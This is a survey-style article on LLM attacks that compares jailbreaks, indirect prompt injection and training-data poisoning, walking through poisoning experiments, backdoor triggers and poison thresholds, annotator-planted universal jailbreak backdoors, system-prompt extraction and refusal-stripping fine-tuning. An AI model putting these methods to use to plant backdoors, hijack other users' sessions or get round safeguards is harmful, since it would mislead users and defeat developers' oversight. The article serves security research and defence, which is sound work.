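# Attacker goals that only training-data poisoning can achieve

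## What jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning each let an attacker change

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next short piece, over and over. It learns to do this from a very large set of examples. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents all run on such models. In an agent, software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or an email account so that it can carry out tasks in several steps.

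Jailbreaks and prompt injection give a language model deceptive text to read while it is in use, whereas training-data poisoning plants material in the data from which the model learns. Poisoning generally takes more access and patience, so it is worth the trouble only for goals that the other two attacks can't achieve.

### From training data to a running assistant

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they collect text from across the public internet and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting that text. This takes weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. No human could read all the training text, and much of it comes from websites the developer does not control.

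Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they gather preference data, which are judgements by people or other AI models about which of two answers is better. They typically use these judgements to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the assistant to favour answers that score well. Much of a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes from post-training. The datasets are far smaller than in pre-training, but outsiders still contribute to them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the external contractors who supply such data.

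After training, the company copies the same weights onto many servers, so a million people can hold separate conversations with what is in effect one model. In each session, the software gives the model a text that begins with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, and continues with whatever the user types. Many products also add retrieved text, such as web pages, emails or company documents relevant to the question. When the session ends, the model no longer has this text, and its weights are unchanged.

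An attacker can change the text in one session or the weights used in every session. The text is an easy target because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an outsider has entered as ordinary data. The report is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and its glossary is the closest the field has to a standard vocabulary.

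### Three attacks, and whose session each one affects

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's main user and needs only "query access", the ability to send the model messages. The attack affects the attacker's own session. As *Patcher* (2026) notes, it does not change the model's weights, so the next person to open the same chatbot gets the model as the company released it.

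Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in text that a model reads while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection. It requires resource control, the power to alter a document or web page that the model will take in during use. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. Van hamme's *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a job candidate who hides instructions in a résumé telling a company's screening model to let it through. The candidate never opens the screening software, but the attack works only in a session where the model reads that résumé.

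Training-data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs control over part of that data, but may not need to do anything when the model is used. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned pre-training data as embedded in the model's parameters, with persistent effects on its behaviour. Every copy of those parameters therefore includes the change.

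Many poisoning attacks aim at a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a word, a string, a topic or a situation. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks in which nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use, because the trigger occurs naturally in what people write. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) splits a backdoor attack into an injection phase, when the attacker corrupts the model, and an activation phase, when a triggered input brings out the behaviour. Somebody has to supply the trigger if it is a secret string, but ordinary users will supply it unknowingly if it is a common subject of conversation.

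A backdoor is also hard to find by testing, because developers check models on sample questions and a model that misbehaves only under rare conditions can pass. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an attacker who wants the backdoor to work when the trigger is present and the model's behaviour and abilities to stay intact otherwise.

### Aims and routes

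These definitions are not settled. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates jailbreaking from prompt injection by the adversary's goal. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or a goal of it. Van hamme treats jailbreaking purely as the goal of bypassing a model's safety features, and prompt injection and poisoning as methods of reaching it. He includes poisoning because a backdoor can switch off refusals whenever a keyword appears.

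Van hamme distinguishes an attacker's goal from the method used to achieve it, which is useful even for readers who prefer the NIST definitions. A single goal can be achieved by several methods. Vassilev and colleagues organise their taxonomy around the same distinction, listing some attacks more than once because the same technique can serve different goals.

The distinction matters because a successful poisoning experiment shows only that poisoning *can* achieve a goal, not that the goal *requires* it. Showing that takes a comparison with other attacks. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) includes one. The attack aims to make Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, speak negatively about a chosen subject while otherwise behaving normally. The paper tests this with 200 questions about each subject. Without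 any attack, Alpaca gave no negative answers about Joe Biden. Adding an explicit instruction to each question to slant the answer made 11% of the answers negative. Poisoning 1% of the post-training examples, 520 in all, made 44.5% negative with no such instruction in the input.

Poisoning did better here because Alpaca was bad at following the open instruction. When Yan and colleagues gave the same instruction to text-davinci-003, a more capable, unpoisoned OpenAI model of the time, 44% of its answers were negative. With a model that follows instructions well, an attacker who can put a sentence into the input gets about the same slant as one who corrupts the training data. The advantage of poisoning is that it also affects conversations where the attacker cannot put in the sentence.

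That suggests sorting attackers' goals by who receives the altered output. Some attackers want something for themselves, such as instructions the model would normally refuse to give, while others want to change what the model does for other people. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on models that write insecure code, makes the same distinction. In its account, a jailbreaker is the end user and the victim is often unclear, whereas a third party who causes a model to write vulnerable code harms whoever uses that code and sometimes benefits directly.

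The four kinds of goal in the NIST taxonomy fit this division only roughly. Misuse enablement, where an attacker gets around restrictions on a model's output, mostly concerns the attacker's own session. Integrity violations (making a system give wrong or slanted results) and availability breakdowns (making it useless) mostly concern other people's sessions. Privacy compromises can involve either. An attacker can extract a company's system prompt in their own session, but stealing a stranger's emails through an assistant requires influence over the stranger's session.

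An attacker may want to affect other people without wanting to affect everyone. The job candidate cares about only one screening session, in which the model is meant to read the résumé. Poisoning a model used by millions would be far more than the candidate needs to do to get an interview.

### The replacement test

For any attacker goal, the question is whether someone with no access to the training data could reach the same result another way. Four narrower questions help to answer it.

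1. Does the aim need effects in sessions the attacker never touches?
2. Must it work with no attacker present at the time of use?
3. Must the victim's input look ordinary?
4. Must it last across sessions and updates?

An attacker can reach a session by typing in it or by getting text into it, for instance through a planted web page. If the attacker's goal involves only sessions they can reach this way, a jailbreak or prompt injection may be enough. If the goal requires the behaviour to appear in other sessions, that is the strongest sign that the behaviour has to be stored somewhere every session shares.

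The second question, whether the attacker must be present when the model is used, rules out less than it seems to. A jailbreak requires the attacker's presence, but a page planted for prompt injection works without it. Yan and colleagues count it as an advantage of their poisoning attack that it requires "no intervention during inference", meaning while the finished model is running. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise contrasts their attack with indirect injection, which has to deliver its instructions through retrieved text. The two attacks do differ in what the input must contain, but neither needs the attacker to be present. A backdoor triggered by a secret string can fail this test, because someone who knows the string has to get it into the conversation.

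An injection leaves instructions in the text that the model reads, where a filter may catch them or an investigator may find them in the logs. A backdoor that responds to an ordinary topic needs no such instructions, so the logs show only an ordinary question from the user. Yan and colleagues point out that this could appeal even to a dishonest developer, who could slant a model through the system prompt but would risk exposure if a user extracted the prompt or someone reviewed the logs. A backdoor that relies on an odd-looking trigger string is less well hidden, because the string appears in the input and may be noticed.

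Duration is more complicated, because "persistence" has more than one meaning. For the replacement test, persistent behaviour is carried by the model itself and present in every copy and session without further action by the attacker. Fendley and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for how well a poisoning attack keeps working after conditions change. They distinguish persistence despite defences, through further training, and when the model is used for a different task. They measure it by retaking the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker intended, after the change. If *M* is the poisoned model and δ is the change, persistence is ASR(δ(*M*)). An attack that falls from 90% to 30% after retraining therefore has a persistence of 0.3, as does one that falls from 35% to 30%, so the figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

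Whether poisoning survives in this narrower sense varies widely. Of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 35 dealt with persistence despite defences, 23 with persistence through further training and 20 with persistence on new tasks. In one of these studies, further training on clean examples completely removed a backdoor triggered by news of later events. In others, including work on models that write code, backdoors survived such training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of applying preference data, greatly weakened one set of attacks on instruction data.

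A planted web page may even last longer than poisoning. If the company retires a poisoned model and trains a new one on clean data, the attacker has to start again. The new model can still read the page, as long as it stays online and the software keeps retrieving it. However, the page can affect only sessions that load it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people hold a million sessions with an assistant in one month. The attacker opens 50 of them. In 2,000 others, the assistant reads a web page the attacker has planted, and in 10,000 the user brings up a topic the attacker wants to influence. Suppose also that each attack is tried once in every session it can reach and succeeds in 40% of them.

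| Attack | What must be in the session | Sessions within reach | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The attacker's own prompt | 50 | 20 |
| Prompt injection | The planted page | 2,000 | 800 |
| Backdoor, secret string known only to the attacker | The string, typed by the attacker | 50 | 20 |
| Backdoor, topic as trigger | An ordinary question on the topic | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Nothing in particular | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

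All million sessions run on the poisoned weights, but that alone is a poor guide to how many people an attack affects. The backdoor with a secret string reaches the same 50 sessions as the jailbreak and takes far more work. An attacker might still prefer the backdoor if jailbreaks had become unreliable, but not for its reach. Poisoning without a trigger has by far the largest reach, but it is also the most likely to be discovered because the developer's own tests would expose it.

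With these numbers, the backdoor that responds to a topic reaches 10,000 sessions, five times as many as the planted page. But if the assistant searches the web whenever the topic comes up, and the planted page is always among the results, injection reaches the same 10,000 sessions without any change to the training data. If the assistant answers from its weights without searching, the page reaches no sessions. How much an attacker needs poisoning to achieve a given aim therefore depends partly on the product, and can change when a company adds a search function.

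The equal success rates are the least realistic part of the example. Real rates differ between attacks and between models, and they rise when an attacker can try repeatedly. A jailbreaker who fails can rephrase and try again within minutes, while someone who poisons training data may wait months to learn whether the data was used to train a model.

### Lasting behaviour without poisoned data

Four "yes" answers show that an aim needs persistent behaviour, but not that it needs training-data poisoning, because an attacker can also alter a deployed system in other ways, such as editing its weights, changing its system prompt or poisoning its memory. Fendley and colleagues distinguish *data poisoning*, where the victim trains a model on corrupted data, from *model poisoning*, where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Vassilev and colleagues similarly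 separate control of training data from control of the model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* lists tampered data and tampered weights as alternative ways to plant the same backdoor.

The available routes depend on who the attacker is. An employee who can edit the system prompt or swap the model file has little need to wait for a training run. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes such insiders from adversaries who can influence only the training data. An outsider who can only publish text on the web may have no way to change the weights of a company's model except through its training data.

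## One experiment that tried four aims side by side

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what an attacker could achieve only by getting text into a model's pre-training data. They pre-trained language models on data containing a small amount of poison, then used clean data to turn them into chatbots. They did this separately for four goals: making a model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt, comply with harmful requests, or favour a particular product or false fact. Earlier research on poisoning large language models had mostly dealt with post-training because pre-training is so expensive.

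The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (weights), which is small for a chatbot today. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), and the attacker supplied 0.1% of those tokens. The attacker could choose what the poisoned documents contained but not when they appeared in training, and knew nothing about the model's design or post-training.

Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both steps, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. This is a fairly weak criterion, since even a small effect can meet it.

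### Gibberish on a trigger

In the paper's example of why an attacker might want gibberish, a publisher puts the trigger on its own web pages so that a chatbot that retrieves those pages can't produce anything useful from them.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions followed by the trigger. They then used a separate model, Llama-3-8B-instruct, to calculate each answer's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to that model. An answer counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which roughly means the scoring model gave the average token less than a 1% chance of coming next.

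After post-training, up to 100% of the poisoned models' answers were gibberish when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean models on the same measure.

This was the strongest of the four attacks, so Zhang and colleagues also tried it with less poison. It worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. At 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried, the effect was no longer clear.

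### Repeating a private prompt

Companies often treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and prompts can contain private information. This attack's trigger was meant to make the model repeat all the text that came before the trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each prompt the model reproduced in the right order, taking the best of up to ten answers.

The experiment compared the backdoor with a handcrafted attack from *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023), which only sends messages to an unpoisoned model. The handcrafted attack extracted more on the smallest model, but the backdoor extracted more on the larger ones, where its success also grew faster as the attacker collected more answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions.

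### Complying with harmful requests

The jailbreak backdoor's trigger was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues added the trigger to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and counted unsafe answers with an automated safety classifier. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the clean models.

Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the backdoor's failure to safety training, because the models could not reliably comply with harmful requests even before it. Complying requires a model to write a coherent answer to a question it has not seen before, which is harder to learn than producing random characters or copying text from its context. The trigger did change what the models wrote, but it often made the text incoherent.

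This also explains why the result does not contradict earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly fails to remove backdoors. Their models had learned the backdoor before safety training began.

The failure may have more to do with these models than with the goal. Zhang and colleagues based them on OLMo, an open family of language models, but had the resources for only about 5% of OLMo's full training run. Their clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. A more capable model might learn to comply when given a trigger from the same amount of poison, and Zhang and colleagues don't rule this out.

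### Favouring a product or a false fact

The attack on the model's preferences had no trigger, since the goal was to influence anyone who asked about the subject. Zhang and colleagues prepared 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. They picked the favoured product at random (HP printers over Epson, for example), but the favoured factual claim was always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison they generated 50 questions, using 40 to poison the model and ten to test it.

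The test compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, one favouring the attacker's choice and one favouring the alternative. Poisoned models gave the attacker's answer the higher probability more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, and the difference remained after post-training. The paper reports the increases in a chart whose scale goes up to 25 percentage points, so poisoning made this result more frequent but did not guarantee it.

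This result has two limitations. The test shows which of two prewritten answers a model assigns a higher probability, which may differ from what it would write for a user. The effect may also be weaker in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same product comparisons on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Poisoning raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pre-training but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

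### Which of the four needed poisoning

Three of the four attacks persisted, but the replacement test divides the goals differently.

| Goal | Effect after clean post-training | Sessions the attacker wants to affect | Route without access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Very strong | Those that load a page containing the trigger | Possibly prompt injection |
| Repeating a private prompt | Strong, except in the smallest model | The attacker's own | Asking the model in the right way |
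| Complying with harmful requests | None that the test could detect | The attacker's own | Jailbreaks |
| Favouring a product or false fact | Modest | Everyone's | None with the same reach |

Prompt theft is the clearest case of a goal that does not need poisoning, because Zhang and colleagues used an attack without poisoning as their baseline. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had already tested that attack on 11 models, counting a prompt as stolen if they recovered at least 90% of its tokens. They stole 68% of prompts from the most resistant model and 95% from the most vulnerable. On GPT-4, the attack cost less than a dollar per prompt. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to steal from.

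Companies have had time to respond since then, but attackers can still extract system prompts through conversation. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that they recovered all or nearly all of the system prompt from each of the 41 commercial models they tried, although they mostly had to judge success by whether repeated attempts agreed, since the true prompts were secret. A backdoor might extract a little more of a prompt or take fewer attempts, but the attacker would have to plant the data and wait for a company to train on it, when a conversation with the existing model would probably have been enough.

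It is less clear that the publisher who wants gibberish needs a backdoor. The trigger has to be on the page, so the publisher must already be able to put text in front of the model, which is all prompt injection requires. Zhang and colleagues did not compare backdoors with prompt injection. A backdoor could still have an advantage if models had become good at ignoring instructions in retrieved text.

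Favouring a product in everyone's answers is the only one of the four goals for which poisoning offers an outsider something that easier attacks do not. A jailbreak can reach almost none of the conversations that matter, and a planted web page misses many of them. But the measured effect was modest and, in the later test, mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. The experiment's most dramatic result, near-total gibberish, came from a goal that few attackers are likely to have.

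### How much poison an attacker needs

For a model trained on a trillion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means a billion tokens of the attacker's text. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, poisoning would become less practical as training sets grew. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether attackers need a fixed share, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

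In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, again trying to make them produce gibberish on a trigger. In the main runs, larger models trained on proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed number of poisoned documents was a much smaller share of the data for the largest model than for the smallest.

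The poisoned share of the training data mattered very little. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This fits reasonably well with the earlier experiment, in which a million poisoned tokens were clearly enough and 100,000 were not.

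Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other made chat models comply with harmful requests, which Zhang and colleagues had tried and failed to do. This time the poison was in the fine-tuning data, and the models could already hold a conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused. The success of this backdoor supports the view that the earlier one failed because the models could not yet write coherent answers.

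The 250-document figure comes from the gibberish experiments, so it does not show that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to do anything more useful. They did not test whether those backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean data, its backdoor gradually weakened. Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code.

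More recent work suggests that harder goals are possible but may require more poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent secretly use one of its tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the threshold for web documents, because fine-tuning examples are a different kind of data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor for running an attacker's command survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, more strongly in larger models.

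### Can an attacker get into the training data?

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, object that poisoning research often assumes such access without justifying it. Large developers usually keep their datasets private, and they also clean them. Meta, for instance, filtered web text for safety and quality before pre-training its Llama models. Developers supervise the production of post-training data even more closely.

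He and colleagues add that even an attacker who gets poison into one stage of training has no control over the later stages, which may dilute it. Zhang and colleagues' results are a partial answer to this second point, since the effects of three of their four attacks outlasted two stages of clean training, but the results do not settle whether an attacker could get poison in.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues took up that question two years before the objection appeared. They investigated whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a large dataset, while hundreds of earlier papers had studied what such data could do to a model.

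Carlini and colleagues began with ten datasets used to train image models. Each was a list of web addresses, and the image at an address could change after someone compiled the list. They calculated that in 2023 an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60.

Their other target, Wikipedia, matters more for language models because nearly all of them train on it. Developers generally use periodic snapshots of the site, which can preserve a malicious edit even if an editor later removes it from the live page. Using records of past edits, and without altering any pages, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the documents in an English snapshot. They expected a real attacker to reach far fewer, because the estimate ignores other defences, such as limits on rapid editing and bans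 on abusive users. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited the weakness in two of the image datasets and found none. They also reported the problems to the people responsible for the data. Six of the ten datasets now come with a digital fingerprint for each image, so that anyone downloading the data can discard images that have changed. This check also discards images that changed for innocent reasons. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The researchers proposed delaying each Wikipedia snapshot long enough for editors to undo vandalism.

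This work shows that access is a realistic assumption, and He and colleagues cite it as an example of a practical attack. Zhang and colleagues used it to defend their poisoning rate of 0.1%. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pre-training data, so an attacker who controlled 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the total, well above that rate.

That calculation depends heavily on the dataset. Graf and colleagues, who study poisoning through public comment sections, found that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset for OLMo models. An attacker who controlled 6.5% of those would control about 0.004% of all documents. If the attacker's share of tokens were similar, that would be enough for the gibberish backdoor but far below the rate at which Zhang and colleagues tested the other three goals.

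Part of the objection still stands. Text that gets into a public dataset may still be removed when a particular company cleans its data before training. Zhang and colleagues expected some of their poison to survive ordinary filters, but did not test this, and outsiders can't easily find out when companies keep their data private. The objection is stronger for post-training data, which outsiders cannot influence just by publishing on the web. Attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply it, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less.

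An attacker who needs only 250 documents has a smaller task, but still has to get them into the training data. Anthropic argued that this had always been the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

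## Getting harmful instructions: an aim that jailbreaks usually serve

The annotators a company pays to produce preference data are the outsiders best placed to poison it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a dishonest annotator could plant a secret password in a chatbot. The chatbot would answer any harmful question if the request contained the password, and would otherwise refuse as usual.

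Rando and Tramèr called this a universal jailbreak backdoor. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrower effects, such as making a model speak negatively about one chosen subject.

### What a dishonest annotator could achieve

The annotator in this scenario could write any request, but could only choose between two answers generated by the model. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In each altered comparison, they added the trigger to the request and marked the more harmful answer as preferred.

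They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in the usual two stages. They first trained a reward model, which scores answers, and then used it to train the chatbot with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The annotator could not rate the answers that the chatbot wrote in the second stage, because the reward model scored those.

Corrupting the reward model took very little poisoned data. A sound reward model scores a safe answer to a request above a harmful one, and the attacker wants the reverse whenever the request contains the trigger. Trained on clean data, the smaller reward model ranked 73% of test pairs correctly. With 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) poisoned, it ranked only about 43% correctly when the trigger was present, and with 5% poisoned, 28%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer's ordinary checks would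 not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot itself was much more resistant. Rando and Tramèr gave it 224 test requests, with and without the trigger, and had an unpoisoned reward model score one answer to each. At both model sizes, the backdoor generally appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO went through the data twice, or if all the poison concerned a single topic, murder, though the backdoor then had little effect on other topics.

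The gap between the two models probably arises because the reward model can influence the chatbot only by scoring the chatbot's own answers. If the chatbot rarely writes a harmful answer to a request containing the trigger, the corrupted reward model has little to reward. More poisoned requests create more opportunities to reward such an answer. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the whole process tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

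However, the PPO stage also made the backdoor universal. When Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, the trigger did not work on unfamiliar requests.

They thought a 5% share would probably be impractical for a real attacker, even though their set-up helped the attacker by using the same requests in both stages of training and leaving the labels unchecked. A company could make the attack harder by having one annotator write the request and another judge the answers.

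### Why a later experiment needed a tenth as much poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant the same kind of backdoor. They used the same dataset and three models of about the same size, but trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO.

DPO has no separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot itself, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. A poisoned label therefore affects the chatbot directly, with no later stage in which its effect could be lost. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage structure protects it.

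But their own results show that DPO accounts for only part of the difference. They poisoned either randomly chosen comparisons or the ones they expected to influence training most. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 answered 200 test requests containing the trigger. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the table gives the average ratings.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Picked at random | Picked for influence |
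|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons at random had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and it took about 4% at random to match the effect of 0.5% chosen well. That 4% is close to Rando and Tramèr's figure, which also came from random selection. Training time also mattered. After two passes instead of five, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons scored 2.09 when they were well chosen and 1.99 when they were random.

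To choose well, the attacker needs to see the whole dataset and have a model already trained on the clean version of it. An annotator is unlikely to have either. A different model would be a poor substitute, because the most influential comparisons varied from model to model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to an attacker with something like an insider's knowledge, while 5% is more realistic for an ordinary annotator.

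How the attacker chooses which comparisons to poison seems to matter less under PPO. Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the comparisons whose two answers differed most in harmfulness, and found that this corrupted the reward model about as well as choosing comparisons at random.

Even under DPO, a model can learn the poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned and training made one pass through the data. A Pythia model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and 98.7% after. But on new requests, it wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted only 30% of the time. For a Qwen model, the share of pairs rose from 1.3% to 99.6%, and the success rate on new requests was 7%. This may be because DPO rewards a wider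 gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and the gap can widen without the preferred answer becoming likely.

Some newer training methods don't use preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct, gives a dishonest annotator nothing to corrupt. Rule-based rewards work well for mathematics and code, but are harder to apply to refusals because someone or something has to judge whether a request is harmful.

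### Easier ways to get the same answer

If the attack works perfectly, the attacker can type a password and get harmful instructions in their own conversation. This goal gets a "no" to all four questions of the replacement test. It involves only the attacker's own sessions, the attacker is there to type, and no victim's input must look ordinary. The effect also doesn't have to last, since one successful conversation may be enough. So the goal does not require poisoning either preference data or pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues tried to achieve it by poisoning pre-training data and failed.

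An attacker can get harmful instructions without defeating a well-defended chatbot, because many capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately. Basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any separate safety filter, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. The institute put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who needs only abilities that were new last year has little reason to attack a closed model.

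Someone who wants to use a closed model may be able to fine-tune a copy of it. Several companies let a customer upload training examples and receive a customised version that only that customer can use. This fine-tuning can remove the copy's refusals. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate to as little as 3.6%. They also fine-tuned 23 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, though Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern.

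In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the same research group, FAR.AI, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune. The researchers scored answers from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible), and their best method came close to 1 on nearly every model. Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Most of the OpenAI models they checked also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge. The paper concludes that releasing a model that customers can fine-tune amounts to releasing an "evil twin" with the same abilities and no safeguards.

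The only Anthropic model in that comparison was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the company's best models at the time. But *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that a small amount of fine-tuning still weakened refusals in both proprietary and open-weight models.

FAR.AI calls these attacks data poisoning, but under the replacement test they count as a substitute for poisoning the developer's data. The attacker needs only a customer account, not access to the public model's training data, and the attack changes only the attacker's copy of the model.

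### What a universal jailbreak costs now

How much easier these routes are depends on the effort a jailbreak takes, which has changed a lot since 2023. The most useful measure is the time needed to find a *universal* jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests to the same model and so is the closest equivalent to Rando and Tramèr's password.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested up to late 2025, and the jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as they would have without safeguards. But the effort required rose steeply. On requests related to biological weapons, the institute's experts broke one leading model in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. To break another, released six months later, they had to invent a new technique, which took more than seven hours. The institute expected novices to take far longer.

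Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took his team about five hours to break on biological requests but about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. The time for biological requests ranged from about half an hour to five hours across companies. Davies attributed the progress mainly to the money and effort companies had put into defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

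In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

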